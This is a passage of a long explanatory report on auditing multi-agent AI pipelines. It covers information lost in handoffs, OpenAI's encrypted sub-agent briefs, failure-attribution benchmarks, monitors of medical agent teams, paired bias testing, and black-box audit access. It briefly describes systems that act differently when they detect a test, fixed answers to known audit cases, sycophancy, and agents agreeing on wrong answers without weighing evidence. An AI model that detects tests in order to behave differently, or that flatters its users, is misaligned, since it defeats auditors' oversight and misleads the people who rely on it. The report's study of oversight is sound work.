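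In Claude Code, the researchers could see what reached the orchestrator. When the orchestrator, Claude Opus 5, read the files itself, it noted in all 180 runs that the false record lacked provenance (information about its origin). When a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the files instead, its reports included this warning in only 96 of 180 runs. The system gave the false answer in 54 of the 84 runs without the warning (64%) and in 21 of the 96 runs with it (22%).

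Wang and Mannby caution that this link may not be causal, because they did not randomly assign which reports would contain the warning. Haiku may have left it out in runs that were harder for other reasons. Another of their Claude Code tests supports the caution. The system gave the false answer in 4 of the 55 runs whose reports kept the provenance warning and in 16 of the 125 whose reports did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Even when Opus 5 received a warning, it failed in 22% of runs, compared with under 1% when it read the record itself, so the orchestrator also contributed to the failures.

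Opus 5 also checked less when it delegated, averaging 3.2 rounds of tool use instead of 6.3. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion to verify a claim, but they have not tested this by forcing or forbidding a check.

Some false records fooled the strong models even when the models read them directly, including in all 180 runs of one Codex test. The table covers tests in which the strong model could detect the false record, because those are the only tests where delegation could make detection worse.

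A separate simulation illustrates the data-processing inequality. A worker that had accepted a false claim wrote a report, and another model gave the final answer from that report alone. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, repeated the error in 751 of 757 runs. When the researchers also supplied the original record, none of the five made an error in 780 runs, even though the workers were wrong as often as before.

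Simple precautions also helped in a real product. Without them, the system gave the false answer in 15 of 40 runs. That number fell to three with a check that required the sub-agent to quote the original record, to one with a check that warned that the files might be unreliable, and to zero when the orchestrator was told to read the record itself. Forty runs each are too few to show which precaution is best.

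A lender has a similar incentive to create this weakness. Reading the documents that applicants upload takes a lot of computing power, so it is an obvious job for a cheaper model.

### OpenAI encrypts the brief

In all these experiments, the losses were accidental. An auditor with the full trace could compare the brief with the original request, or the report with the files. In June 2026, OpenAI removed part of that trace from Codex.

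Codex's models run on OpenAI's servers, but the client, the program on the developer's computer, is open source and keeps a local log. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) compares log entries from before and after the change. An earlier entry contained a readable brief, "Review the authentication changes and report regressions," while a later one contained only ciphertext. The server now encrypts the brief before sending it to the client. The client cannot decrypt the brief, so it stores the ciphertext and sends it back when it starts the sub-agent. The server then decrypts it for the sub-agent's model.

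Developers can still see a sub-agent's commands, tool calls, code changes and result. But if the sub-agent deletes the wrong file, they can't tell from the log whether the orchestrator ordered the deletion or the sub-agent misunderstood a correct brief. They often need to know which happened to trace the fault to one component.

Codex already hid the models' reasoning in a similar way. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that a brief is different because it directs another agent to act, while reasoning stays within one model. The distinction is useful to auditors because an agent's written reasoning can be misleading, whereas a brief is part of the sub-agent's input. Whatever the orchestrator's reasons were, an auditor who reads the brief can see what instructions the sub-agent received.

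OpenAI merged the change, pull request 26210, on 5 June. On 13 June, the developer ignatremizov filed issue 28058, *Regression*, on Codex's public tracker, complaining that the change removed the "readable task audit trail". *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) describes the proposed remedy, in which Codex would still deliver the encrypted message but also save a readable copy in the developer's own records. This would apply to new tasks, follow-up tasks and other messages between agents. A community-made version of Codex has implemented the remedy.

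At first, some developers could avoid the encryption by choosing a different setting or model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, GPT-5.5 required it for a time, then apparently returned to readable messages. The larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, still required it, but the smaller Luna did not. According to hyrax.dev (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's configuration data selected the encrypted mode, so leaving the feature out of a project's settings made no difference. Some developers also reported that sub-agents failed to start work because the system could not decrypt their briefs.

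OpenAI gave no reason in the pull request. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026) reports that an OpenAI contributor declined the request for a readable copy and said the protocol was still "under development". The issue was still open on 25 July.

The Decoder discusses two possible motives. One is to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a better model's output. Briefs are useful training material because they show how a strong model divides up a hard task. The other motive is privacy. OpenAI's API already encrypts some intermediate data so that a customer can send it back in a later request without OpenAI storing readable text on its servers.

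The proposed readable copy, kept on the customer's own computer, would still let OpenAI avoid storing customers' text. But if OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, the copy would give customers the material it is trying to protect. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* treats secure delivery and readable records as independent concerns, though they are independent only if OpenAI is not trying to keep that material secret from customers.

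A readable copy would also need to be accurate. The client can't make one because it can't decrypt the message. If the orchestrator writes the brief a second time in a readable field, the two versions could differ, and the customer would have no way to notice. OpenAI's server could avoid this problem by making the copy from the same text, though customers would still have to trust the server.

### What customers can see in December 2026

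OpenAI's programming interface still encrypts messages between agents in multi-agent mode, according to the company's documentation. The documentation, which covers the GPT-6.2 models and describes the mode as a beta, also says that reasoning summaries (short readable accounts of a model's reasoning) are unavailable in this mode.

Developers can still see the structure of a run. Each message identifies its sender and recipient. The record of a new sub-agent shows its name, which agent created it and how much of the earlier conversation it inherited. Developers can also log agents' requests to use their own tools, because those requests pass through their software. An auditor could draw the tree of agents and list what each one did with those tools, but could not read the instructions the agents sent each other. If a sub-agent inherited the whole conversation, the auditor would at least know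 most of what it had to work with.

According to the documentation, all the agents in a multi-agent request run on the same model. This reduces the risk Wang and Mannby found, because the orchestrator cannot end up relying on a weaker model's reading of the evidence. A developer who connects separate models can still introduce that risk.

OpenAI also offers other records of Codex's activity. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published a month before the encryption change, describes how companies can export logs of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked or permitted network connections. Enterprise and education customers can also get activity logs through a compliance service. The article's examples do not include messages between agents. OpenAI notes that ordinary security logs record what happened but leave the security team to work out why, and it presents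 Codex's logs as a way to fill that gap. When work is delegated, the brief is often the most direct explanation of why a sub-agent acted as it did.

Claude Code exposes more of the exchange than Codex does. It forwards the sub-agent's turns, so Wang and Mannby could count the reports that mentioned missing provenance. They had no equivalent access to Codex, so they could not repeat the count there. This comparison covers only what the two products show, and Claude Code's visible reports still omitted the warning in almost half the runs.

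### Reasons to keep sub-agents separate

One reason to limit what each agent sees, even though handoffs lose information, is that models often perform worse as their context fills up, which researchers call context rot. A sub-agent can read 20 web pages and return one paragraph, leaving the orchestrator's context free for the rest of the task. OpenAI lists this kind of focus and the speed of parallel work as benefits of sub-agents.

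Delegation does not always improve accuracy. Stojanovska and colleagues compared it with a single agent across 32 combinations of model, subject and period. Compulsory delegation lowered accuracy in 21 of them and raised it in 10. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-30B, was more accurate with delegation in six of its eight combinations. But each prompt asked for at most five facts, so the study may understate the benefit on long tasks that would overfill a single agent's context.

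Cost is another reason to hand work to sub-agents. Wang and Mannby note that a cheaper model often costs a tenth as much per token, and that shorter contexts need less computation. The total saving depends on the task, because several agents can use more tokens in total than one agent would.

Separation can also protect confidential information. A sub-agent that looks up the address of Ruiz's employer doesn't need the reason she took leave, and it can't leak that reason if it never receives it. A lender might also want a second agent to assess an application without seeing the first agent's conclusion, so that a mistake by the first doesn't influence the second.

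These reasons concern what each *agent* can read, so an auditor could still read more. Stojanovska and colleagues point out that sending every sub-agent's full trace to the orchestrator would use up the context that delegation saves. A lender could instead store the traces in a log that no agent reads, which would take up storage but no context. The log would contain sensitive details such as Ruiz's family circumstances, so the lender would need to restrict access to it.

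Protection against copying is harder to reconcile with auditing, because a vendor worried about copying wants to hide the agents' messages even from the customer. The vendor could let an independent auditor read them under a confidentiality agreement, but the customer would have to rely on the auditor's account of what its own agents told each other.

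## When a pipeline goes wrong, can the responsible component be found?

Even if Ana Ruiz's lender stores every brief, report and tool call in a readable log, someone still has to work out from it which component caused the lender's refusal. In recent tests of failure attribution, the best language-model systems identified the right agent in about two-thirds of failed runs and the right step in about half. They did worse on long runs, and researchers don't agree on what the right answer is.

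### The first mistake and the last chance to catch it

Suppose the lender has improved its pipeline by adding a notes field to the document reader's form and a new agent that checks the completed form against the uploaded files. In Ruiz's run, the document reader and the checking agent both overlook her employer's letter.

| Step | Component | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deciding agent | Assigns the files |
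| 2 | Document reader | Records three amounts and leaves the notes field blank |
| 3 | Checking agent | Approves the form |
| 4 | Income estimator | Averages the amounts to $2,100 |
| 5 | Credit-risk scorer | Returns 17% |
| 6 | Deciding agent | Refuses the loan |

The failure becomes visible only at step 6. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates this "final failure symptom" from the step that caused it.

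Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause through a hypothetical correction. Take a failed run τ, replace agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* with a correct action, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run τ′. Let *Z* be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. The mistake is a decisive error if:

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

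If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. Correcting either step 2 or step 3 would have saved Ruiz's loan. The document reader made the earlier mistake, so it is responsible.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. After step 2, Ruiz's run could still have succeeded, because the checking agent's job was to catch omissions. After step 3, no component would look at the letter again, so by this test the checking agent is responsible.

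Both answers help the lender, since one shows where the error entered and the other shows where the safeguard failed. But a tracer (a method or model for failure attribution) could give the same answer on two benchmarks and be right on only one. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) finds no agreed definition across the field.

Finding the cause of an error when one agent instructs another requires a separate rule. *CoLFA* (2026) describes the one used in the LongRCA benchmark. If an instruction already contains the decisive error, the step that issued it is the cause. If the recipient departs from the instruction or adds a new decisive error, the recipient's step is the cause. By this rule, the orchestrator that asked about a song instead of a novel was responsible for the wrong answer, and the sub-agent that correctly answered its question was not.

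None of these definitions fits Ruiz's original case well. The fault was in the design of the form, which is not a step in the run, so a tracer that has to pick a step will attribute the failure to a component that worked correctly.

### Three ways to read a failed run

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 came from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm, and 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The tasks were real-world questions that required steps such as searching the web. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

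The researchers then tested three ways for GPT-4o to find the same answers. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are the averages across both kinds of system, with and without the task's correct answer:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
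| Search by halves | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the responsible agent, but it was worse than guessing for finding the step where the error occurred. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging agents requires a view of the whole run, while models struggle to pick out one detail from a long text.

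The methods were more dependable across many runs. On the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A lender could use such a ranking to decide which component to repair first, but Ruiz could not use it to find out what happened in her case.

### What a fuller record adds

Who&When's logs show what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of Who&When's cases cannot be reliably judged from outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems and includes each agent's inputs, the tool logs and metadata such as the system's design. They tested a GPT-4o tracer that could look up individual steps and then removed parts of the record.

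| Record available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs hurt the search for the step more than the search for the component. In Ruiz's case, a log of only outputs would show three amounts and a refusal, but not that the reader had received the letter. Encrypted handoffs, like those in Codex, also remove part of the input record.

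The tracer in these tests had the task's correct answer. Without that answer, its accuracy with the full trace fell to 59.1% for components and 26.1% for steps. This matters in lending because nobody can look up whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. The tracer found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error may show no effect until much later. Ruiz's pipeline also goes wrong near the start, although it is much shorter than those runs.

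Human experts did not fully agree either. Before discussion, TraceElephant's three annotators scored 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information about the failure instead of noise. For example, if some experts blame the reader and others blame the checking agent, the lender probably has two things to fix.

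### Changing one step and running it again

Counterfactual replay tests whether a suspected step caused a failure by changing that step and re-running the system. In Chen and colleagues' version, the tracer picks up to three suspected steps. The system runs again up to each one, where the agent receives an altered input to steer it away from the supposed mistake. The tracer then checks whether the problem returns in the next three steps. This raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3% in identifying the responsible step and from 65.9% to 66.7% in identifying the responsible component.

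The researchers did not run each task to the end, because many failures came from flaws in a system's design that a single correction would not overcome. Their replay therefore shows whether a change helps locally, but not whether it would have made the task succeed.

Ruiz's lender could replay her application more easily, since most of its steps are simple calculations. Replacing $2,100 with $2,600 would get her the loan, but so would raising the lender's ceiling from 15% to 18%, and that doesn't make the 15% ceiling a mistake. Replay can show which changes would have altered the outcome. To decide which of them corrects an error, the auditor also needs to know what each component was supposed to do.

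Replay can also produce training data for a specialised tracer. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected runs from six multi-agent systems. For each failed run, a model that knew the correct answer proposed a small correction at each step in turn until one made the run succeed. That step became the label. The researchers also corrupted one step in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train a small model, Qwen3-8B. The training rewarded it for naming the right agent and for coming close to the right step.

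The trained tracer beat much larger models on many of the tests, but sometimes only narrowly. Without the correct answers, it found the decisive step in 12 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, compared with 11 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the algorithm-built systems, Claude Sonnet 4 led by 38.8% to 37.3%. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce AgenTracer and three other tracers, none of which had runnable code available, and could not match the published results.

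### Accuracy in late 2026

General-purpose models have since overtaken that tracer on the algorithm-built systems. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested Claude Opus 5 on Who&When in two ways. In one, it read the whole log. In the other, one agent first drew a map of the run, showing which later work reused which earlier output. A second agent then traced the failure backwards along the map, checking the log before it moved the blame to an earlier step. None of the tracers in this table had the correct answers:

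| Tracer | Algorithm-built: agent | Step | Magentic-One: agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| AgenTracer (2025) | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, map | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on the algorithm-built systems. GPT-5.5 found the decisive step in 45.2% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found it in 45.2% to 50.0% across repeated tests. Accuracy also depends on the method. In *DeFA* (2026), three other models read all 184 runs step by step and found only 22% to 27% of the decisive steps.

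Progress on Magentic-One is less clear. An older method that used GPT-4o had already found 29.3% of the decisive steps in its runs, the same as Claude Opus 5 with the map. There are only 58 runs, so each one changes the score by 1.7 percentage points and small differences mean little. Run length probably explains much of the gap between the two kinds of system, since the algorithm-built teams took at most ten steps and Magentic-One's runs had up to 130.

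The layout of the log also affected accuracy. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy at finding the faulty step rose from 20.6% to 48.4%, while Claude Opus 5's rose only 2.4 points. A weaker model may therefore seem bad at tracing failures mainly because the log is badly organised.

Errors are much easier to attribute in single-agent runs with one planted error. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose creators made 12,326 failed runs by adding one error to each of a set of successful runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Real pipelines can contain several errors at once, including accidental ones.

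### When only the final text survives

All these methods need a log of which agent did what. If someone copies a system's answer into an email or a report, the copy doesn't include that log. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose embedding each agent's identity in the text itself, a method they call implicit execution tracing.

Each agent has a secret key. As its model picks each token, software uses the key to make some choices slightly more likely, in a pattern that readers don't notice. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the finished text and calculates which agent's pattern fits best. A change in the best fit marks where one agent's writing ends and another's begins.

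In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that guessed from the text alone managed less than 33%. The signal did not measurably reduce accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

The recovered names were less useful for finding faults. When the researchers removed the agents' names from Who&When's logs, ordinary tracers identified the responsible agent in at most 4% of runs. This rose to 22% to 24% with names recovered from the signal, but was 33% to 54% with the intact log. The best accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose only from 10.3% to 14.7%.

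Nian and colleagues assume that every agent cooperates and that the auditor has the keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal. Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate removal or forgery. A lender that rents its model would also need the provider's help, because the signal has to be added while the model generates tokens.

The method would not help Ruiz much. The deciding agent wrote her whole refusal letter, so the signal would correctly identify that agent but reveal nothing about the others. The reader's three amounts are too short to carry a reliable pattern, and the explanation was omitted, so there was no text to mark.

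### Agreement without evidence

An auditor can also check a system while it runs, instead of reading the log afterwards. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, did this with six systems in which agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. They first identified ten kinds of failure from earlier logs. A separate auditing model then checked for these failures at set points in 14,400 cases, without changing what the agents did.

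| Phase | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent states a finding that the case doesn't support | 16.6% |
| Discussion | Agents repeat their first views instead of rechecking the evidence | 98.4% |
| Discussion | Incompatible claims remain unresolved | 9.3% |
| Final decision | The answer follows an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| Final decision | A wrong consensus overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

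In one case, an agent initially chose the right answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that mistake and unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. In another, three specialists chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer, and the agent that wrote the summary treated the conflict as a difference in terminology. An auditor who looked only for disagreement in the final answers would have missed both problems.

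Deference to roles appeared in 35% of first-round summaries and 69% of third-round ones. Longer discussion may not have caused the rise, because the cases that reach a third round may be the hardest or most disputed. Repetition is a weak warning sign because it occurred in nearly every case, and repeating a correct view does no harm.

The auditing model made mistakes too. Medical experts reviewed 200 of the failures it reported and 200 checks where it had found none. By majority vote, they rejected 48 of the reported failures and found six that it had missed. Its reports are therefore better suited to choosing cases for human review than to assigning blame. The cases were benchmark questions rather than real consultations.

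For a lender, the equivalent would be to compare the new claim with the original file after each handoff. In Ruiz's run, a check right after step 2 could have caught the missing explanation before any later component relied on the amounts.

### When two faults share the blame

Reid and colleagues give three reasons an investigator may fail to find the cause. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to recognise in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They think better record-keeping would solve the first two problems. TraceElephant's results suggest that records alone won't solve the second, since about 70% of decisive steps went unidentified even with full traces.

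Blame is also hard to assign when there are two clear faults. Suppose Ruiz's credit file wrongly lists a default, in addition to the mistake about her income. The scorer would return these risks, and the lender's ceiling is still 15%:

| | Correct credit file | False default |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $2,600 | 13%, approved | 16%, refused |
| Income of $2,100 | 17%, refused | 21%, refused |

With a starting figure of 21%, correcting either fault alone still leaves Ruiz without a loan. Replaying the run with one change at a time would therefore not identify either fault as the cause, and by Zhang and colleagues' definition the run would contain no decisive error.

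The reader and the checking agent are in the opposite position, because the refusal needed both of their mistakes. Correcting either one would have prevented it. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, distinguish the two situations with a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

Here *X* is a minimal set of actions, including the component's own, that would have to change together to prevent the outcome. *W* is the set of other actions that the test has to hold fixed, and it is empty in both examples. The reader and the checking agent each get a degree of 1, since changing either action would have prevented the outcome. The income error and the false default each get 1/2, since both would have to change.

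Shapley values would give each fault half the blame in both situations. Those shares add up to the whole, so they could be used to split a compensation bill between two vendors. Du and Chen's degrees need not add up to 1 and are not meant for splitting compensation.

A fair division of responsibility also depends on each component's duties. Du and Chen tested a pipeline in which several agents solved mathematics problems and an aggregator had to combine their answers by a stated rule. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had done its duty. When the researchers changed the duties but not the events, the verdict on fault changed in about 70% of cases. Vendors and lenders would therefore need to agree on each component's duties before a failure, when none of them knows which version will favour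 it.

A tracer also has to recognize when no one is at fault. Du and Chen gave language-model judges simulated accidents that no one had caused. The judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. These judges ran on older open models, so newer ones may do better.

Du and Chen's own system made no such errors and scored perfectly on their simulated accidents. However, the benchmark defines responsibility the same way the system does, so the perfect score mainly shows that the calculation works. The system also needs a signed record of every message, and components that behave exactly the same way when rerun. With a rented model, it can provide only statistical evidence from repeated runs.

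Du and Chen prove that, under those conditions, the record can clear a component that followed its rules. They also prove that, even then, no method based on the record alone can both clear every such component and catch every wrong output that caused harm. In Ruiz's original case, such a record could clear the document reader, which broke no rule, but a trace of the run would not show who designed the form.

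## Can the whole system be tested from outside without opening its components?

An auditor who cares only about decisions could send complete applications through the pipeline and compare the results, without tracing faults or reading the components' internal states. The results would include joint effects that separate tests of the components miss. If an auditor had sent the 200 applicants through both the résumé screen and the skills test, they would have counted 60 passes in group A and 20 in group B without either vendor's records.

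### Matched applications

In paired testing, an auditor submits two applications that differ only in the detail whose effect they want to measure. Ana Ruiz's lender could submit her file with and without her employer's letter. The system would refuse both versions, which would show that the letter made no difference.

Economists have long used matched résumés to study discrimination by employers, but writing them by hand is slow. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) automates the method to test the software employers use to rank applicants. One language-model agent suggests personal characteristics to vary. Another writes neutral résumés, then adds those characteristics while trying to keep the qualifications the same. A third translates the résumés, and a fourth notes which characteristics a reader could infer. Software then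 ranks the résumés against a job description and calculates nine measures.

The test includes some résumés that don't fit the job, because otherwise a system could pass by raising the score of everyone in a particular group, qualified or not.

The demonstration used five jobs, 100 base candidates and ten versions of each résumé, one neutral and nine altered:

| Measure | Needed to pass | Altered versions |
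|---|---|---|
| Average change in match score | At most 0.02 | 0.001–0.007 |
| Average change in rank, divided by shortlist length | At most 0.50 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Share of applicants entering or leaving the top 10 | At most 5% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Share of the neutral top 10 that stays | At least 0.80 | 0.84–0.92 |
| That share divided by the neutral version's | At least 0.80 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Share of qualified applicants in the top 15 | At least 0.80 | 0.82–0.88 |
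| Ranking quality (higher if qualified applicants are nearer the top) | At least 0.80 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Change in the share of qualified applicants in the top 15 | At most 0.10 | 0–0.04 |
| The larger of that change and the same change for unqualified applicants | At most 0.10 | 0–0.04 |

Of the 90 checks, 86 passed, four were flagged for investigation and none failed. Seven of the passes were automatic because they compared the neutral version with itself. One flag concerned the version describing an older woman with a disability, which moved applicants by an average of 5.3 places. The other three concerned ranking quality, including that of the neutral version.

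The design can miss a penalty that applies equally to every woman. Each version competes only against other résumés of the same version, so such a penalty would leave the women's order unchanged. If the software took 0.015 off every woman's score, the change would be within the permitted 0.02 and the other eight measures would match the neutral version's. In a real pool, that penalty could push many women below men. An auditor could detect it by placing one altered résumé at a time among unaltered competitors.

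Every altered version also changes at least two characteristics, so the test can't show which one mattered. The test had no second neutral version to show how far rewording alone moves a candidate in the ranking. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, ran the test once on a stand-in ranking system. They say it needs repeated trials before anyone relies on the results, and they have not released the code.

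Paired tests can also check whether a system chooses the better applicant. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 186 job descriptions to create résumés that met the required qualifications, then removed some of those qualifications or added preferred ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, but many models scored below 95%. The models also did not reliably declare a tie between equally qualified candidates, and some favoured Black and female candidates for software jobs. This method does not require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, but it works only when one candidate has all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more.

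### A disparity without a source

An outside test can reveal a disparity without showing where it arises. A hiring ratio of 0.72 could come from ratios of about 0.85 at both the screen and the interview, or from a ratio of 0.72 at the screen and 1 at the interview. The employer would need to change both stages in the first case but only the screen in the second. Telling these cases apart requires the intermediate results, and tracing an individual failure requires even more information.

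Some stages are also hard to test with invented applicants. They can't attend an interview and have no credit-bureau file, so an auditor would need the lender's help to test Ruiz's pipeline from start to finish.

### How many applications are enough?

Late stages need large samples because few applicants succeed there. If two groups' true success rates are *p* and *q*, the approximate number of independent cases needed in each group is:

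*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the rates were equal, the test would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size, at 80%.

| Success rates | *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) | (*p* − *q*)² | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.49 | 0.01 | 385 |
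| 5% and 4% | 0.0859 | 0.0001 | About 6,700 |

The selection-rate ratio is 0.8 in both rows, but the gap between the rates is ten times smaller in the second, so its square is 100 times smaller. Barcelona's employment agency forwarded Spanish candidates at a rate of 0.518%. At that rate, detecting a ratio of 0.8 would take about 68,000 independent cases per group. Even samples that large would show only that the rates differ, not that their ratio is below the four-fifths threshold.

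Matched pairs can reduce the sample size needed because each application serves as its own comparison. If *p* and *q* are the two rates being compared and *d* is the share of pairs that get different decisions, the auditor needs roughly 7.84 × *d* / (*p* − *q*)² pairs. For rates of 5% and 4%, that is about 780 pairs if 1% get different decisions and 2,350 if 3% do.

Random variation between runs increases *d*. Gao and Jiang's experiments showed that the same screening procedure can treat the same application differently from one run to the next. An auditor should therefore submit some identical applications twice to measure how often decisions change by chance. Purely random changes go in both directions and tend to cancel out in the average, but they make a real difference harder to detect.

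### Cases that a test misses

A large random sample can still miss unusual cases. If one application in 1,000 includes a letter explaining unpaid leave, an auditor would need about 3,000 random applications for a 95% chance of including at least one. An auditor who knew that the document reader's form had no field for explanations could immediately write a test application with such a letter.

Test results also become outdated when a component changes, such as when the vendor replaces its scorer after the audit. Vadlamani and colleagues recommend monitoring systems after deployment and continually estimating the risk that they break a rule. However, monitoring can't replace paired tests because real applicants don't arrive in matched pairs.

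A system could also behave differently when it detects a test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced cars' emissions when it detected an official test. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows an auditor's test cases could fix the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. In a pipeline, a vendor could do this without the lender's knowledge. Auditors can make such cheating harder by keeping their cases secret, basing them on real applications and submitting them through the ordinary application channel.

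### The dispute over black-box access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued more broadly that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule out others without further assumptions. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs can also be wrong about the cause of a decision.

They argue that white-box access helps auditors search for failures more efficiently by letting them calculate how small changes to an input affect the output. It can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, an auditor might worry that a chatbot flatters users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier can predict a user's politics from the model's internal representations, that is stronger evidence against the problem than replies that show no such flattery.

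*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, works with any design and carries less risk than deeper access. AI systems also suit this kind of test because auditors can query them repeatedly. The paper also discusses when auditors need more than black-box access.

Whether a system can be tested from outside depends on what the auditor wants to find out, as Goyal and colleagues' comparison of access levels showed. *AuditBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for hidden behaviours in language models, running an investigating agent with different black-box and white-box tools. In Ruiz's case, the most useful information is a list of the fields on the reader's form, which requires outside-the-box access but no weights or activations.

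Developers may object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests remotely without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms at the developer's offices. Nuclear inspectors already make on-site visits, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended black-box access as a minimum and deeper access for high-stakes questions. It described deeper access as "highly limited" in practice. So there is some agreement that different questions need different levels of access, but much less progress in getting developers to grant the deeper levels.

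### Calculating a disparity without sharing records

Secure computation lets owners calculate a joint result without disclosing their individual records. For example, the vendors of the résumé screen and the skills test could count how many people in each group passed both, without either vendor revealing who passed its own stage.

For each applicant, let *a* be 1 if they passed the screen and 0 if they didn't, and let *b* be the same for the skills test. The product *ab* is 1 only if they passed both. A standard method uses a helper whom both vendors trust:

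1. The helper gives the screen vendor random numbers *r* and *t*, and gives the skills vendor a random number *s* and a number *u*, chosen so that *t* + *u* = *rs*.
2. The screen vendor sends *x* = *a* − *r*, and the skills vendor sends *y* = *b* − *s*. The random numbers hide the test results.
3. The screen vendor calculates *xy* + *yr* + *t*, and the skills vendor calculates *xs* + *u*. These two numbers add up to *ab*.
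4. Each vendor adds up its numbers for everyone in a group and reveals only the total.

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number, such as 1,000. For an applicant who passed both tests, the vendors' numbers might be 643 and 358. They add up to 1,001, which leaves a remainder of 1, but no one can learn anything about the applicant from either number alone.

When the vendors combine their totals, they get 60 for group A and 20 for group B, the same counts as an end-to-end test. They need matching applicant identifiers and group data, and the helper must not see the messages the vendors exchange. The method doesn't stop a vendor from entering false results, and totals for very small groups can reveal information about individuals.

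### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a way to detect when someone has secretly substituted another model. The proofs could also help outside evaluators. Pogorelec notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) that evaluators can't otherwise confirm that the model they tested is the one in service.

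*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main building blocks. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It then runs the model in exact arithmetic and records the intermediate values. A protocol called sumcheck verifies the large sums inside the model, and lookup tables cover operations that are hard to express as sums.

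Here is how sumcheck works for a tiny model that multiplies the inputs 3, 1, 2 and 4 by the secret weights 2, 1, 3 and 1 and adds the results to get 17. The provider labels the four positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and writes two formulas that return the right weight and input at each position:

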